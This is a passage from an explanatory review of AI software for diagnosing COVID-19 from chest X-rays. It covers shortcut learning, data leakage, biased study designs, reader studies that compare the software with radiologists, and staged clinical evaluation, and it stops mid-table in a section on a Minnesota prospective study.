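The edits show what a marker can do in a particular image, but the fall in AUROC better measures how much shortcuts mattered overall. Even the lower figures may be too high, because patient position differed between infected and uninfected people in a similar way in both datasets, so this shortcut would have kept working when the researchers swapped them. The researchers conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of the networks' performance. External validation, which tests a network on patients from institutions that supplied no training data, is therefore necessary, but it can still overstate performance if the new collection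 has the same flaw.

*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a separate 2021 study, also argues that these networks probably learned irrelevant features and would do poorly on images from new sources.

### Repeated images, healthy controls and doubtful labels

A network can also score well because it has met the test patients before. If developers split a collection at random by image, two X-rays of one person can fall on different sides. With 70% of the images in training, the chance that a test image has at least one companion there is

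1 − 0.3^(*m* − 1)

for a patient with *m* images. That is 70% for two images and 91% for three. In the COVID-19 collection that Zhang and colleagues obtained from the Henry Ford hospitals in Detroit, infected patients had two X-rays each on average.

Having X-rays of the same patient in both the training and test sets could greatly inflate measured accuracy. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the network correctly labels every test image whose patient also appears in the training set, and 75% of the rest. If 70% of the test images show such patients, its measured accuracy is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.75, or 92.5%. The real effect is probably smaller, since two X-rays of one patient can look quite different. Azeem and colleagues do not describe splitting their images by patient, so some of ConXNet's 97.8% accuracy could come from this overlap.

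Exact duplicates can also inflate reported accuracy. Roberts and colleagues warn that anyone can upload images to many public collections, and that people combine these collections and release them under new names. They call the results "Frankenstein" datasets. In one of these, one component collection already contained another. The developers of one network reported external validation on a dataset that included both of their training datasets.

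When all the controls are healthy, a network can do well by flagging any opacity, but it would misclassify bacterial pneumonia or heart failure as COVID-19. In the Israeli emergency department that Kerpel and colleagues studied, about three-quarters of the uninfected patients had opacities. A network that flagged all of them would have a specificity of about 25% there, even if it had made almost no mistakes on healthy controls. Images taken from publications cause a related problem, because authors tend to publish unusual or severe cases.

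The labels can also be wrong. Public collections do not guarantee that every "COVID-19" image comes from a patient with a confirmed infection. Private collections were better labelled, since 23 of the 32 papers that used them relied on PCR or antibody tests. In a few papers, people had assigned the diagnosis from the images themselves, so testing the network measured its agreement with a person's reading and gave little evidence of whether it could detect infection. Some developers also overlooked that even a study with good PCR labels cannot show that a network is better than PCR, because every disagreement counts as the network's mistake.

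### What the systematic reviews found

Roberts and colleagues searched for papers published between 1 January and 3 October 2020 on machine-learning models that used chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. They found 2,212. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, they read 319 in full, and 61 described their methods well enough for detailed review (62 in the version published later). They judged none of the models fit for clinical use.

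Of the 61 papers, 54 had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, and the other seven had an unclear risk in at least one. The most common problem was the choice of patients, which created a high risk of bias in 45 papers. Only 13 papers reported external validation, and one of these tested the network on its own training data. Of the 37 papers that used only neural networks, 23 gave no confidence intervals, and 26 did not report the ages and other characteristics of the patients in each part of the data.

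The verdict may be somewhat harsh. The reviewers excluded 258 of the 319 papers for poor documentation, and they note that this was not a judgement on the models' quality. A useful network could have been among them, but a hospital could not have known which one. One of the 12 papers that Born and colleagues rated as highly mature described CV19-Net, a network for X-rays whose developers used images from five hospitals and 30 clinics. It had an AUROC of 0.92, with a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 79%. This result is respectable but well below the 97% or 98% reported in papers that relied on public collections.

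A "living" review in the *BMJ*, led by Wynants, covered a wider field and added new studies as they appeared. It included models that use any kind of patient data, such as symptoms and blood tests, to find infection in the general population, diagnose people with symptoms, or predict how the illness will develop. Roberts and colleagues based their assessment of bias on its approach. Zhang and colleagues cite both reviews for the conclusion that very few of the many models did well in real clinical tests.

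Reviewers can only identify a risk of bias, not measure how well the models performed. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) tested published designs, including many that Roberts and colleagues had reviewed, on data from several hospitals. The results contradicted the original papers, many of which had reported AUROCs above 0.90.

### Removing everything except the lungs

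If markers and shoulders are the problem, one remedy is to remove them from the images. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (*Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, 2021) trained one network to outline the lungs and blanked out the rest of each image. They then trained other networks to classify 2,678 X-rays as COVID-19, other lung opacities or normal. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines sensitivity *s* and positive predictive value *q* as 2*sq*/(*s* + *q*) and equals 1 for a perfect test.

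The best F1 score for COVID-19 was 0.94 with whole images and 0.83 with the lungs alone. Teixeira and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. They suggest that the networks were using notes such as "AP Portable", which appear on X-rays of patients too ill to stand. Some of the drop could also come from losing useful information, since outlining the lungs can cut away the parts of them that overlap the heart.

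However, segmenting the lungs did not remove all traces of an image's source. When the researchers trained networks to identify which of the two main collections an image came from, the average F1 score was 0.93 with whole images and 0.78 with the lungs alone.

In Teixeira and colleagues' hardest test, the COVID-19 images used for training and testing came from different collections. The best network reached an F1 score of 0.74 and an AUROC of about 0.9. These scores may overstate how well it detected COVID-19, because nearly all the uninfected patients in both the training and test sets came from a single collection that contained no COVID-19 images. A network could therefore score well by recognising that collection and calling everything else COVID-19. Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge that the test was not free of bias.

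The remaining traces may lie in the picture quality. X-ray machines and their software differ in contrast and sharpness, and these differences affect the lungs as well as the background. To look for them, Zhang and colleagues randomly split 46,894 normal X-rays from 2011 to 2016 into two groups, changed the sharpness of one group, and trained a network to tell the two apart. Although none of its training images showed COVID-19, the network separated the COVID-19 images in COVIDx from the others with an AUROC of 0.84. A second network, trained in the same way on contrast, reached 0.81.

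On the Henry Ford images, where infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals and months, these detectors scored between 0.47 and 0.56, close to guessing. They would have scored higher if COVID-19 itself changed the contrast of an X-ray. The contrast difference in COVIDx therefore comes from how people collected or processed the images, and blanking out everything but the lungs would not remove it.

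### Other ways of training

Developers can also train the network on more precise labels. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared two networks for nine chest conditions, none of them COVID-19. One learned from labels showing only whether each condition was present, and the other from boxes that radiologists had drawn around the abnormal areas. For fractures, the first network had an AUROC of 0.93 on images from its own hospital but only 0.51 and 0.55 on two outside collections. The network trained with boxes scored 0.67 and 0.78 on those collections.

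Drawing boxes on X-rays takes radiologists' time, and it helps only when there is an abnormality to mark. Some infected people have X-rays that look normal. This method could improve the diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia, but it offers little for screening people without symptoms.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting and Preventing Shortcuts*, studied age as a shortcut. They trained networks to diagnose heart failure from X-rays skewed towards older patients. Ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.66, and their modified method raised it to 0.84. They knew which shortcut to guard against, but a shortcut is harder to identify when it might be a slight difference in image sharpness.

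### The model tested on 15,097 patients

DeGrave and Janizek's first recommendation, in Physics World, was to collect better data, from both infected and uninfected patients at every hospital. Janizek added that changing the data had mattered far more in their experiments than changing the network's design.

Zhang, Tie and colleagues (2022), from the same Wisconsin group as the sharpness study, followed this approach in *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task*. They trained a network on 17,537 X-rays of 8,066 patients from five Henry Ford hospitals. All the patients had a PCR test within a week of the X-ray, and both the positive and negative groups came from March to September 2020. They then ran four tests with the same operating threshold, the first on patients from the same hospitals from October and the other three on patients from elsewhere.

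| Test patients | Number (infected) | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Ford, October 2020 | 3,454 (334) | 0.82 | 51% | 94% |
| Eleven hospitals in Spain | 4,369 (2,004) | 0.81 | 52% | 91% |
| University of Wisconsin | 3,999 (425) | 0.82 | 50% | 95% |
| Many institutions (MIDRC) | 3,275 (514) | 0.79 | 45% | 92% |

This is the best evidence that such networks do more than recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. The AUROC hardly changed between places with different patients and makes of machine, and no one adjusted the threshold. A network can therefore learn real signs of COVID-19 from X-rays and detect them elsewhere. But this network was far less accurate than ConXNet. It missed about half of the infected patients, and its specificity was below WHO's minimum of 97% in every collection.

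Even these figures leave out the hardest cases. For another network, Zhang and colleagues first removed every X-ray that looked normal, from infected and uninfected patients alike, because they reasoned that such images contained no information about the disease. In practice, a hospital would have to count patients with normal-looking X-rays as negative. Overall sensitivity would then be about half the share of infected people who have an abnormal X-ray. That would be about 35% in the cohort of 64 patients mentioned earlier, where 69% had an abnormal X-ray on admission, and about 1% among the Singapore workers, 2% of whom had visible signs.

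The same step would improve specificity, which matters most in screening. Suppose 20% of uninfected people have an abnormal X-ray and the network wrongly flags 7% of these. Then 1.4% of uninfected people would test positive, a specificity of 98.6%. In the town of 10,000 with 200 infections, that would mean 137 false positives. But with the Singapore figure, the network would find only two of the 200 infected people.

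In their 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues describe training a network on a larger set of Henry Ford images and mention no such filter. The AUROC again held steady, at a slightly lower level: it was 0.78 on new images from the same hospitals and between 0.75 and 0.79 elsewhere.

More training data would probably help only a little. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on groups of 100 to 6,000 patients and found that AUROC followed the curve

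AUROC = *aN*^*k* + *b*

where *N* is the number of patients, *b* the level that the curve approaches, and *a* and *k* are negative (this *a* is unrelated to the share above). On the October patients, 100 training patients gave an AUROC of 0.73, 2,000 gave 0.81 and 6,000 gave 0.82. The exponent *k* was between −0.21 and −0.25, so halving the remaining distance to *b* would take 16 to 27 times as many patients.

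The researchers also fixed the curve at 0.5 for a single patient. With that point and the result for 6,000 patients, *b* is about 0.87. Extrapolating that far is risky. The researchers shrank every X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, so sharper images might do better, as might a different design. Still, the curve is no reason to expect an AUROC near 1 from a larger collection of the same kind.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that such networks are not good enough to diagnose COVID-19 alone. They see more value in using them to decide which X-rays radiologists should read first. They also caution that they used past records, and that only a study of patients awaiting a test result could establish how well the network would perform in practice. That caution is reasonable, since another network's AUROC fell when Minnesota hospitals moved from public data to live patients.

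### Shortcuts in chest X-ray software since the pandemic

The problem extends beyond COVID-19. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is visible on later X-rays. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained networks to detect collapsed lungs. With the largest training set, the AUROC was 0.85 when all the test patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 0.77 when none did. On images from another institution the gap was wider, 0.81 against 0.66. The networks were therefore better at finding patients whom doctors had already treated than those who still needed treatment.

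*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) still names shortcuts as a major reason why so few COVID-19 networks were clinically usable, and warns that adding data does not necessarily help. It presents AutoQC, a free program that summarises large X-ray collections before training and picks out images for a person to inspect, so that developers can correct or allow for imbalances. AutoQC can help only with differences that someone has thought to measure, and a network trained on a balanced collection would still need testing at other hospitals.

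*Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies*, a review from October 2025, still cites the early figures for AI reading of COVID-19 images, with AUROCs of up to 0.95 and sensitivities and specificities above 90%. It says the software reliably supports doctors' decisions, partly because the software can highlight the areas of the image behind each result. DeGrave and colleagues had used the same kind of highlighting on their networks five years earlier, and it often pointed to the letters beside the patient.

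## Reader studies: comparing the software with radiologists and working with them

Zhang and colleagues' network kept an AUROC of about 0.8 at hospitals that had supplied none of its training images, but a hospital cannot decide whether to use the network from that figure alone. It also needs to know whether the software reads X-rays better or worse than the clinicians who already read them. Researchers test this with a reader study, in which several clinicians read the same images as the software. The researchers compare the clinicians' unaided accuracy with the software's, or with the clinicians' accuracy when they can see the software's output.

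These two comparisons can have different results. If the software makes exactly the same mistakes as a radiologist, it is just as accurate, but the radiologist gains nothing from seeing its output. Equal accuracy would still matter to a hospital that has no radiologist, as in premise 3, while a hospital with radiologists needs to know whether they do better with the software.

### What a sound study looks like

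Miyazaki, Ikejima and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-aided diagnosis of chest X-ray for COVID-19 diagnosis*, came close to an ideal study design. Eight radiologists each read the same 180 X-rays twice, once alone and once with the network's probabilities for COVID-19, other pneumonia and a normal chest. The images came from a hospital that had supplied no training images, and PCR had confirmed the infection in every COVID-19 patient. The two sessions were more than a month apart so that the readers would forget the images, and their order was random because readers may improve with practice. The readers' average AUROC for COVID-19 rose from 0.716 alone to 0.762 with the network.

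Having each radiologist read both with and without the software matters because radiologists vary widely in accuracy. Without the software, the eight readers' AUROCs ranged from 0.679 to 0.757, a wider spread than the average gain from using it. If four had read with the software and the other four without it, chance differences between the groups could have hidden the gain or made it look twice as large.

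The statistics must also allow for chance in the choice of readers as well as in the choice of cases. For *R* readers and *C* cases, the variance of the average gain is roughly

σ²(readers)/*R* + σ²(cases)/*C* + σ²(rest)/(*RC*)

where each σ² measures how much the gain varies from that source. Adding cases shrinks the last two terms but leaves the first one unchanged. In Miyazaki and colleagues' study, the gains of the eight readers ran from −0.003 to 0.072, with a standard deviation of about 0.023. Differences between readers therefore add about 0.023/√8, or 0.008, to the uncertainty of the average. With two readers that would be 0.016, however many X-rays they read. The researchers used a "multi-reader multi-case" method, which takes all of this into account, and the gain was still statistically significant.

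### How the choice of cases and readers can flatter the software

The weak point of Miyazaki and colleagues' study is its case mix. A third of the patients had COVID-19, a third had bacterial pneumonia and a third were normal, with other lung diseases excluded. All the X-rays of patients without COVID-19 were taken before the summer of 2019. Any change in the hospital's equipment or image processing by early 2020 could have helped the network tell the two groups apart, and a radiologist would be unlikely to notice it.

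Researchers often "enrich" a study with infected patients because readers' time is expensive. A higher share of infected patients does little harm to estimates of sensitivity and specificity, but the choice of uninfected patients can change specificity a great deal. If a share *h* of them have another lung disease, then

specificity = (1 − *h*)*S*₁ + *hS*₂

where *S*₁ is the specificity in people with healthy lungs and *S*₂ the specificity in people with other lung diseases. Suppose these are 95% and 50%. A study with only healthy controls would report 95%. With *h* at about three-quarters, as in the Israeli emergency department, the same software would have a specificity of about 61%.

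Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays*, used real patients with a negative PCR, but only those whose CT scan showed no pneumonia. That excluded the patients most easily mistaken for COVID-19 cases. Both radiologists and software therefore look better than they would in practice, though the comparison between them may still be fair.

The result of a comparison also depends on which human readers are chosen. A systematic review, *Artificial intelligence for imaging-based COVID-19 detection*, lists a study by Zhou and colleagues in which the software had a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 77.2% on outside patients. Five trainees averaged a sensitivity of 57.2% and a specificity of 76.8%, so they missed far more infections than the software and raised about as many false alarms. Five specialists averaged 71.2% and 89.2%, so they also missed more infections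 but raised fewer than half as many false alarms. Whether the software was better than the specialists depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

A lenient reference standard can also make software look more accurate than it is. In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, a study of 948 emergency patients with breathlessness, commercial software had an AUROC of 0.923 for pneumonia, measured against two radiologists' reading of the same X-rays. When radiologists looked for COVID-19 on these images, their sensitivity was 50.6% and their specificity 73%, so software that agreed with them on every image could still miss about half of the infections.

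### Four comparisons with radiologists

In *COVID-19 on Chest Radiographs*, Murphy and colleagues (2020) tested CAD4COVID-XRay, a Dutch program that its makers had adapted from tuberculosis software. The test images came from 454 patients with respiratory symptoms at a Dutch emergency department in March and early April 2020, of whom 223 had a positive PCR. None of the training images came from that hospital, and the researchers did not exclude patients with other diseases. Three of the authors worked for the manufacturer and a fourth consulted for it, but the other authors controlled the data.

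Six radiologists sorted each X-ray into one of four groups: normal, abnormal without pneumonia, pneumonia unlikely to be COVID-19, and pneumonia consistent with COVID-19. The software's AUROC was 0.81. According to the paper's abstract, the software significantly outperformed every radiologist at that radiologist's highest sensitivity, which was calculated by counting every abnormal X-ray as positive for COVID-19, even if the radiologist had seen no pneumonia. An X-ray correctly marked abnormal because of an enlarged heart would therefore count as a false positive if the patient did not have COVID-19.

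When only X-rays rated "consistent with COVID-19" counted as positive, one radiologist did significantly better than the software, one did worse, and the other four did not differ significantly from it. The radiologists' combined reading classed 217 patients as positive, of whom 79% were infected. This gives a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 80%, compared with 75% and 78% for the software. The study therefore supports a claim that the software performed as well as radiologists, but not better.

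Wehbe, Sheng and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result in the United States in *DeepCOVID-XR*. They trained their software on 14,788 X-rays from the Northwestern health system and tested it on X-rays from a hospital in that system whose images they had kept out of training. Five radiologists read 300 of the test X-rays, one per patient. The software's sensitivity was 71% and its specificity 92%, against 70% and 89% for the radiologists' majority verdict. The AUROC was 0.88 for the software and 0.85 for the radiologists, a difference that chance could explain.

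These patients were fairly easy to diagnose. Three-quarters of the infected patients at the test hospital were ill enough to be admitted, and most of their X-rays came after a positive PCR. In the full test set, the software flagged 59% of the X-rays taken before the first positive PCR (156 of 263) and 80% of the later ones (742 of 929). A hospital that wants to choose a patient's ward before the PCR result arrives should expect a rate closer to 59%.

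In *A comparison of Covid-19 early detection between convolutional neural networks and radiologists*, Albiol, Albiol and colleagues (2022) dealt with this problem by testing only X-rays from a patient's first visit. Their data came from 23 hospitals in the Valencia region. Five radiologists read X-rays from 225 infected and 255 uninfected patients. The software's AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.71 for the radiologists' averaged scores. At a specificity of 70%, the software detected 85% of infections, while the radiologist with that specificity detected 61%.

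This is the best result for software against radiologists in any of the four comparisons. Infected and uninfected patients came from the same months and had similar ages, which removes two common shortcuts. But the training and test images came from the same hospitals, so if some hospitals had a larger share of infected patients than others, the software could have scored better by recognising the hospital. Albiol and colleagues also acknowledge that it may have used signs outside the lungs, such as those of male sex or obesity. They argue that these signs could still be useful to a doctor, which is partly true, but a doctor can see a patient's sex and weight without an X-ray.

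*COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest Radiograph Using Artificial Intelligence* (Baruah, Runge and colleagues, 2022) reports the weakest results. A commercial program and three radiologists read X-rays from 120 patients with symptoms, 60 infected and 60 uninfected. The program had a sensitivity of 65.1% and a specificity of 65.0%, compared with 60.9% and 60.0% for the radiologists. The AUROC was 0.68 for the program and 0.67 for the radiologists.

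Baruah and colleagues have too little data to support their conclusion that the software was "not inferior" to trained radiologists. The 95% interval for the software's AUROC runs from 0.59 to 0.78, so the software could be noticeably worse than the radiologists or noticeably better. To establish non-inferiority, researchers must decide beforehand how much loss of accuracy they would accept and show that the true loss is very probably smaller. Yoshida, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI substitute the first reader in chest radiograph screening?*, chose a non-inferiority design to test whether software could replace a human first reader.

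### Software for the X-rays that radiologists could not classify

Rangarajan, Muku and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence–assisted chest X-ray assessment scheme for COVID-19*, used software to reassess X-rays that radiologists had read as normal or indeterminate. Two radiologists in New Delhi jointly sorted the X-rays of 487 patients, 177 of them infected, into normal, indeterminate, typical of COVID-19, and other disease. The software's result then replaced theirs on every X-ray they had called normal, and on indeterminate ones if the software's confidence was above 70%. Sensitivity rose from 17.5% to 71.75%, and the share of positive results that were correct rose from 65.9% to 81.9%.

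The radiologists never revised their readings in light of the software's output, so the study tests a rule for dividing the work rather than radiologists working with software. It also used an unusual scoring rule that counted only "other disease" as a correct negative. The radiologists got no credit for calling an uninfected patient's X-ray normal, so their specificity was 20%. If every X-ray not called COVID-19 counted as negative, as is usual, the published figures would imply 16 false positives among the 310 uninfected patients before the software's help and 28 after it. Specificity would fall slightly, from 95% to 91%, but the large gain in sensitivity would remain.

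Much of that gain came from X-rays that looked normal. The software classified 92% of these correctly, which supports the case for screening because it suggests that the software can detect signs of infection that radiologists cannot see. Rangarajan and colleagues mapped the areas that most affected the score and found that the software often relied on the heart region. Removing the lungs from the images did not lower its accuracy. They suggest that the infection causes slight changes in the heart, though a radiologist who looked at the images again found no definite changes.

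In one phase of the study, however, the infected patients' X-rays dated from April and May 2020 and the uninfected patients' from January 2018. If many of the normal-looking X-rays came from this phase, the software could instead have separated them by some change in machines or image processing, which would still be detectable with the lungs removed from the images. A later phase recruited infected and uninfected patients together in July 2020. High accuracy on the normal-looking X-rays from that month alone would be much stronger evidence for an invisible trace of infection.

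### Why the results differ

| Study | X-rays (share infected) | Software: sensitivity and specificity | Radiologists: sensitivity and specificity | AUROC: software, radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues, 2020 | 454 (49%) | 75% and 78% | 77% and 80% (joint verdict) | 0.81, not given |
| Wehbe and colleagues | 300 (45%) | 71% and 92% | 70% and 89% (joint verdict) | 0.88, 0.85 |
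| Albiol and colleagues | 480 (47%) | 85% and 70% | 61% and 70% (one reader) | 0.85, 0.71 |
| Baruah and colleagues | 120 (50%) | 65% and 65% | 61% and 60% | 0.68, 0.67 |
| Rangarajan and colleagues | 487 (36%) | 72% and 91% (with radiologists) | 18% and 95% | 0.89, not given |

Part of the variation comes from differences between the patients. Radiologists had an AUROC of 0.85 on the mostly hospitalised Northwestern patients but 0.67 on Baruah and colleagues' patients, and the software's AUROC was lower by about the same amount. Since both did worse on the second group, its X-rays probably contained less evidence of infection.

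Radiologists also differ in how much evidence they require before diagnosing COVID-19. In Albiol and colleagues' study, three of the five readers called an X-ray probable COVID-19 in only 15% to 20% of infected patients, with specificities of 96% to 98%. The Delhi radiologists were about as cautious. Murphy and colleagues' readers called 60% to 79% of infected patients' X-rays consistent with COVID-19. If a study reports only that software found far more infections than radiologists did, the radiologists may have been reluctant to make the diagnosis. Comparing the two at the same specificity, as Albiol and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

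The software in Valencia still outperformed the radiologists after that adjustment. It may have detected early signs that they missed, as Albiol and colleagues believe. But in the two studies that tested software at a hospital excluded from its training, Murphy's and Wehbe's, it performed about as well as radiologists. Testing the Valencia software in another region would show whether its advantage depends on having been trained on X-rays from the same hospitals.

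### What matching a radiologist proves

Wehbe and colleagues' software had an AUROC of 0.88 with PCR as the reference standard and 0.95 with the radiologists' majority verdict as the standard. It was therefore better at predicting the radiologists' verdict than at predicting who was infected. This supports premise 4 in the narrow sense that a network can read X-rays about as well as a specialist.

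This does not show whether the specialist's reading helps find the infection. In *COVID-19 screening in low resource settings using artificial intelligence for chest radiographs*, Murphy, Muhairwe and colleagues (2023) tested the same CAD4COVID-XRay software in clinics and hospitals in Lesotho and South Africa, the kind of places for which its developers had recommended it. Participants had symptoms or, in one of the two trials, recent contact with an infected person. Most of the infections were mild. Among 3,231 people with X-rays, 168 of whom were infected, the software's AUROC was 0.60, compared with 0.81 in the Netherlands.

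A radiologist read the X-rays of all the infected participants and an equal number of uninfected ones. Of the 153 readable X-rays from infected people, 100 looked completely normal. Counting any sign of pneumonia as positive, the radiologist flagged 30% of the infected and 27% of the uninfected. Because the software and the radiologist performed similarly, the researchers infer that the software was working properly and that most of the images contained no sign of the infection.

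The software roughly matched radiologists in both the Netherlands and southern Africa, but was useful for triage only in the Netherlands. At the African study's 5% prevalence, by the formula given earlier for rationing PCR, using the radiologist's readings to choose whom to test would reach about two more infected people per 1,000 than choosing at random. In one of the two trials, antigen tests had a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 98%.

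Ramsey Wehbe said in Northwestern University's *A.I. detects COVID-19 on chest X-rays with accuracy and speed* (2020) that infected patients can have clear lungs, so his team would not use its software to replace testing.

Many clinics have no radiologist, so the software should arguably be compared with whoever reads the X-rays there. Hwang and colleagues compared a commercial product that had not been trained on COVID-19 with five chest radiologists and five doctors from other specialties. Measured against PCR, the software's AUROC was 0.714, while the radiologists averaged 0.701 and the other doctors 0.584. The software would be a clear improvement where those other doctors are the only readers and the patients are ill enough to have pneumonia.

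### Working with the software when it may be wrong

Hwang and colleagues also let every reader revise each verdict after seeing the software's output. The non-radiologists' average AUROC rose from 0.584 to 0.664, while the radiologists' barely changed, from 0.701 to 0.699. In Miyazaki and colleagues' study, the radiologists did improve with software. Their AUROC was 0.716 unaided, and with the network's help they averaged slightly below the network's own 0.786.

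A simple model explains why help from equally good software may be worth little. When reader and software disagree, the reader can switch sides. Let *u* be the share of cases in which a reader who is wrong accepts a correct verdict from the software, and *h* the share in which a reader who is right gives way to a wrong one. Then

change in accuracy = *u* × P(reader wrong, software right) − *h* × P(reader right, software wrong)

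If both are right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, each probability is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 19%. The software then helps only if *u* is larger than *h*, so readers must be able to tell its good advice from its bad advice. If its accuracy drops to 60% at a new hospital, the probabilities become 15% and 30%, and *u* must be more than twice *h*. Readers who learned to trust the software where it worked well could then do worse with it than without it. Such a drop is realistic. A COVID-19 program tested on live patients in Minnesota was right 63.5% of the time, significantly less often than radiologists, according to Applied Radiology's *AI Diagnostic Tool Underperforms in Detecting COVID-19 on Chest Radiographs*.

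The evidence suggests that readers do not simply copy the software. In *Deep learning computer-aided detection system for pneumonia in febrile neutropenia patients*, five radiologists looked for pneumonia on 263 X-rays of patients with fever and few white blood cells. The software had 86.6% sensitivity but only 64.8% specificity. With its help, the radiologists' average sensitivity rose from 75.2% to 79.4%, and their specificity went from 75.4% to 76.8%. If they had accepted every mark, their specificity would have fallen to the software's level. Hwang and colleagues' readers also ended with a higher specificity than the software's 52.2%.

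Averages can hide individual mistakes, however. One of Hwang and colleagues' chest radiologists correctly identified 52 of the 80 infected patients alone but only 47 after seeing the software's output. The same radiologist also made seven fewer false-positive calls with the software. A low score may have led this reader to abandon some correct diagnoses, though a second look at the image could have had the same effect, and the drop in sensitivity was not statistically significant.

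To measure over-reliance directly, researchers need to control the software's mistakes. In *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025), researchers did this by drawing boxes on chest X-rays by hand, with a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, and telling three radiologists that the boxes were AI output. The radiologists read the X-rays with the boxes and, at least two weeks later, without them. Mistakes that appear only when a wrong box is present would be evidence of over-reliance. But because the unaided readings always came second, any benefit from practice would have made them look better.

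*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* applied a stricter design to brain scans. Nine readers, from trainees to specialists, read a set of scans that included some on which the software had falsely marked an aneurysm. The researchers first showed them five correct examples to build their trust in the software, then had them look at the marks before the original images. Each reader used the software for half of the cases in one session and for the other half in a second session at least four weeks later. A COVID-19 version would also need to include false negatives, because a reader who trusts one could send an infectious patient to an open ward.

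### Reader studies of 2025 and 2026

Research has since moved from COVID-19 to software that checks for many chest conditions. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026), which describes such a system from Thailand, cites multi-reader studies in which radiologists were more accurate when they used this kind of software. The Thai researchers also asked chest radiologists how easy their system was to use, since doctors may ignore accurate software if it is awkward.

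Recent reader studies still have weaker designs than the one Miyazaki and colleagues used. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, published in March 2026, six intensive-care doctors looked for collapsed lungs on X-rays. They gave a verdict, saw the software's output and immediately gave a second verdict. The image sets contained more collapsed lungs than usual. This design shows directly which verdicts changed, but a doctor who has already committed to an answer may behave differently from one who sees the software's output at the start. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, from April 2026, had three radiologists report on 50 X-rays with and without AI-drafted text. The researchers balanced the order but set no minimum gap between the two readings, so the radiologists may have remembered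 some images.

Researchers have also begun to compare radiologists with general-purpose multimodal models, which accept both images and text and can answer questions about an X-ray. In *ReXVQA* (2025), three human readers and several models answered questions on 200 chest X-ray cases. MedGemma, Google's medical model, answered 83.84% correctly, while the human readers scored 77.27%, 69.70% and 65.66%. Some other models did far worse, with the lowest scoring 24.75%.

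A model may score well on such questions without using the X-ray. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) examines how far models can answer without it, for instance from clues in the wording of the question. Such clues are a shortcut, like a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray. On the paper's 80 reader-study questions, the majority answer of three human readers was right 76.3% of the time. A newer, small version of MedGemma scored 66.3%, and the best general model scored 69.0% on the 71 questions for which the paper scored it. These results don't contradict those from ReXVQA, because the questions and human readers were different, but they show that MedGemma's lead over human readers depends on the test.

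The gap between radiologists and AI was much larger in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), which used 50 difficult cases from several kinds of scan. Radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. These results date from September 2025, and newer general models may have closed much of the gap. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model could screen for COVID-19, because the exam consists of cases in which an expert can see the answer in the image.

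## Prospective studies and clinical trials before deployment

In a reader study, someone has already selected and checked the images, and no patient's care depends on the result. In a hospital, the software has to retrieve the right image, score it in time to be useful, and pass the score to a doctor who may ignore it or trust it too much. Researchers usually test for these problems in stages so that they can reject a bad product before it affects many patients.

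| Stage | What researchers do | Problems it can reveal | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later patients, same hospital | Score X-rays taken after the training period | The network memorised its training patients, or conditions have changed since | Whether it works elsewhere |
| External validation | Score X-rays from institutions that supplied no training data | It depends on one hospital's machines, markers or patients | Whether it works on live, unselected patients |
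| Silent running | Score patients as they arrive, without clinicians seeing the result | Missing or mislabelled images, slow results, a different mix of patients | How clinicians react to the scores |
| Supervised early use | Let a few trained clinicians use the scores, with someone checking | Misunderstood scores, over-reliance, delays | Whether patients do better |
| Randomised trial | Decide by chance which patients, days or sites get the software | No benefit to patients, or harm | Whether the result holds in later years |
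| Monitoring after release | Keep comparing scores with test results | Accuracy falls after a new variant, machine or update | Mistakes in patients who never have a PCR test |

A randomised trial cannot replace the earlier stages. If patients did no better with the software, the trial alone might not show whether the software had misread the X-rays or the doctors had ignored its readings.

Silent running can also help a hospital decide how to set up a product. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes software that ran silently in seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester. The software can report 124 kinds of abnormality, too many to treat all as urgent. The researchers used 13,802 consecutive X-rays requested by family doctors, along with the X-rays of 1,282 lung cancer patients, to choose which findings should move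 an X-ray up the queue. Their preferred rule had a sensitivity of 95.87% for lung cancer and an estimated specificity of 79.11%. All the cancer patients had visible abnormalities on their X-rays, so the sensitivity excludes cancers that an X-ray cannot show.

### The Minnesota study

The fullest record of a COVID-19 network going through several of these stages comes from 12 hospitals in Minnesota. In *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray Artificial*, Sun, Peng and colleagues (2021) trained a network on local X-rays, 2,220 from infected patients and 36,288 from others, and added images from public collections. To guard against shortcuts, one program removed everything except the lungs, and others set aside unusual images, such as a side view labelled as a frontal one, for a person to inspect. About 10% of images were set aside, so staff would have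 had to handle these even if the network were perfect.

| Test | X-rays (share infected) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
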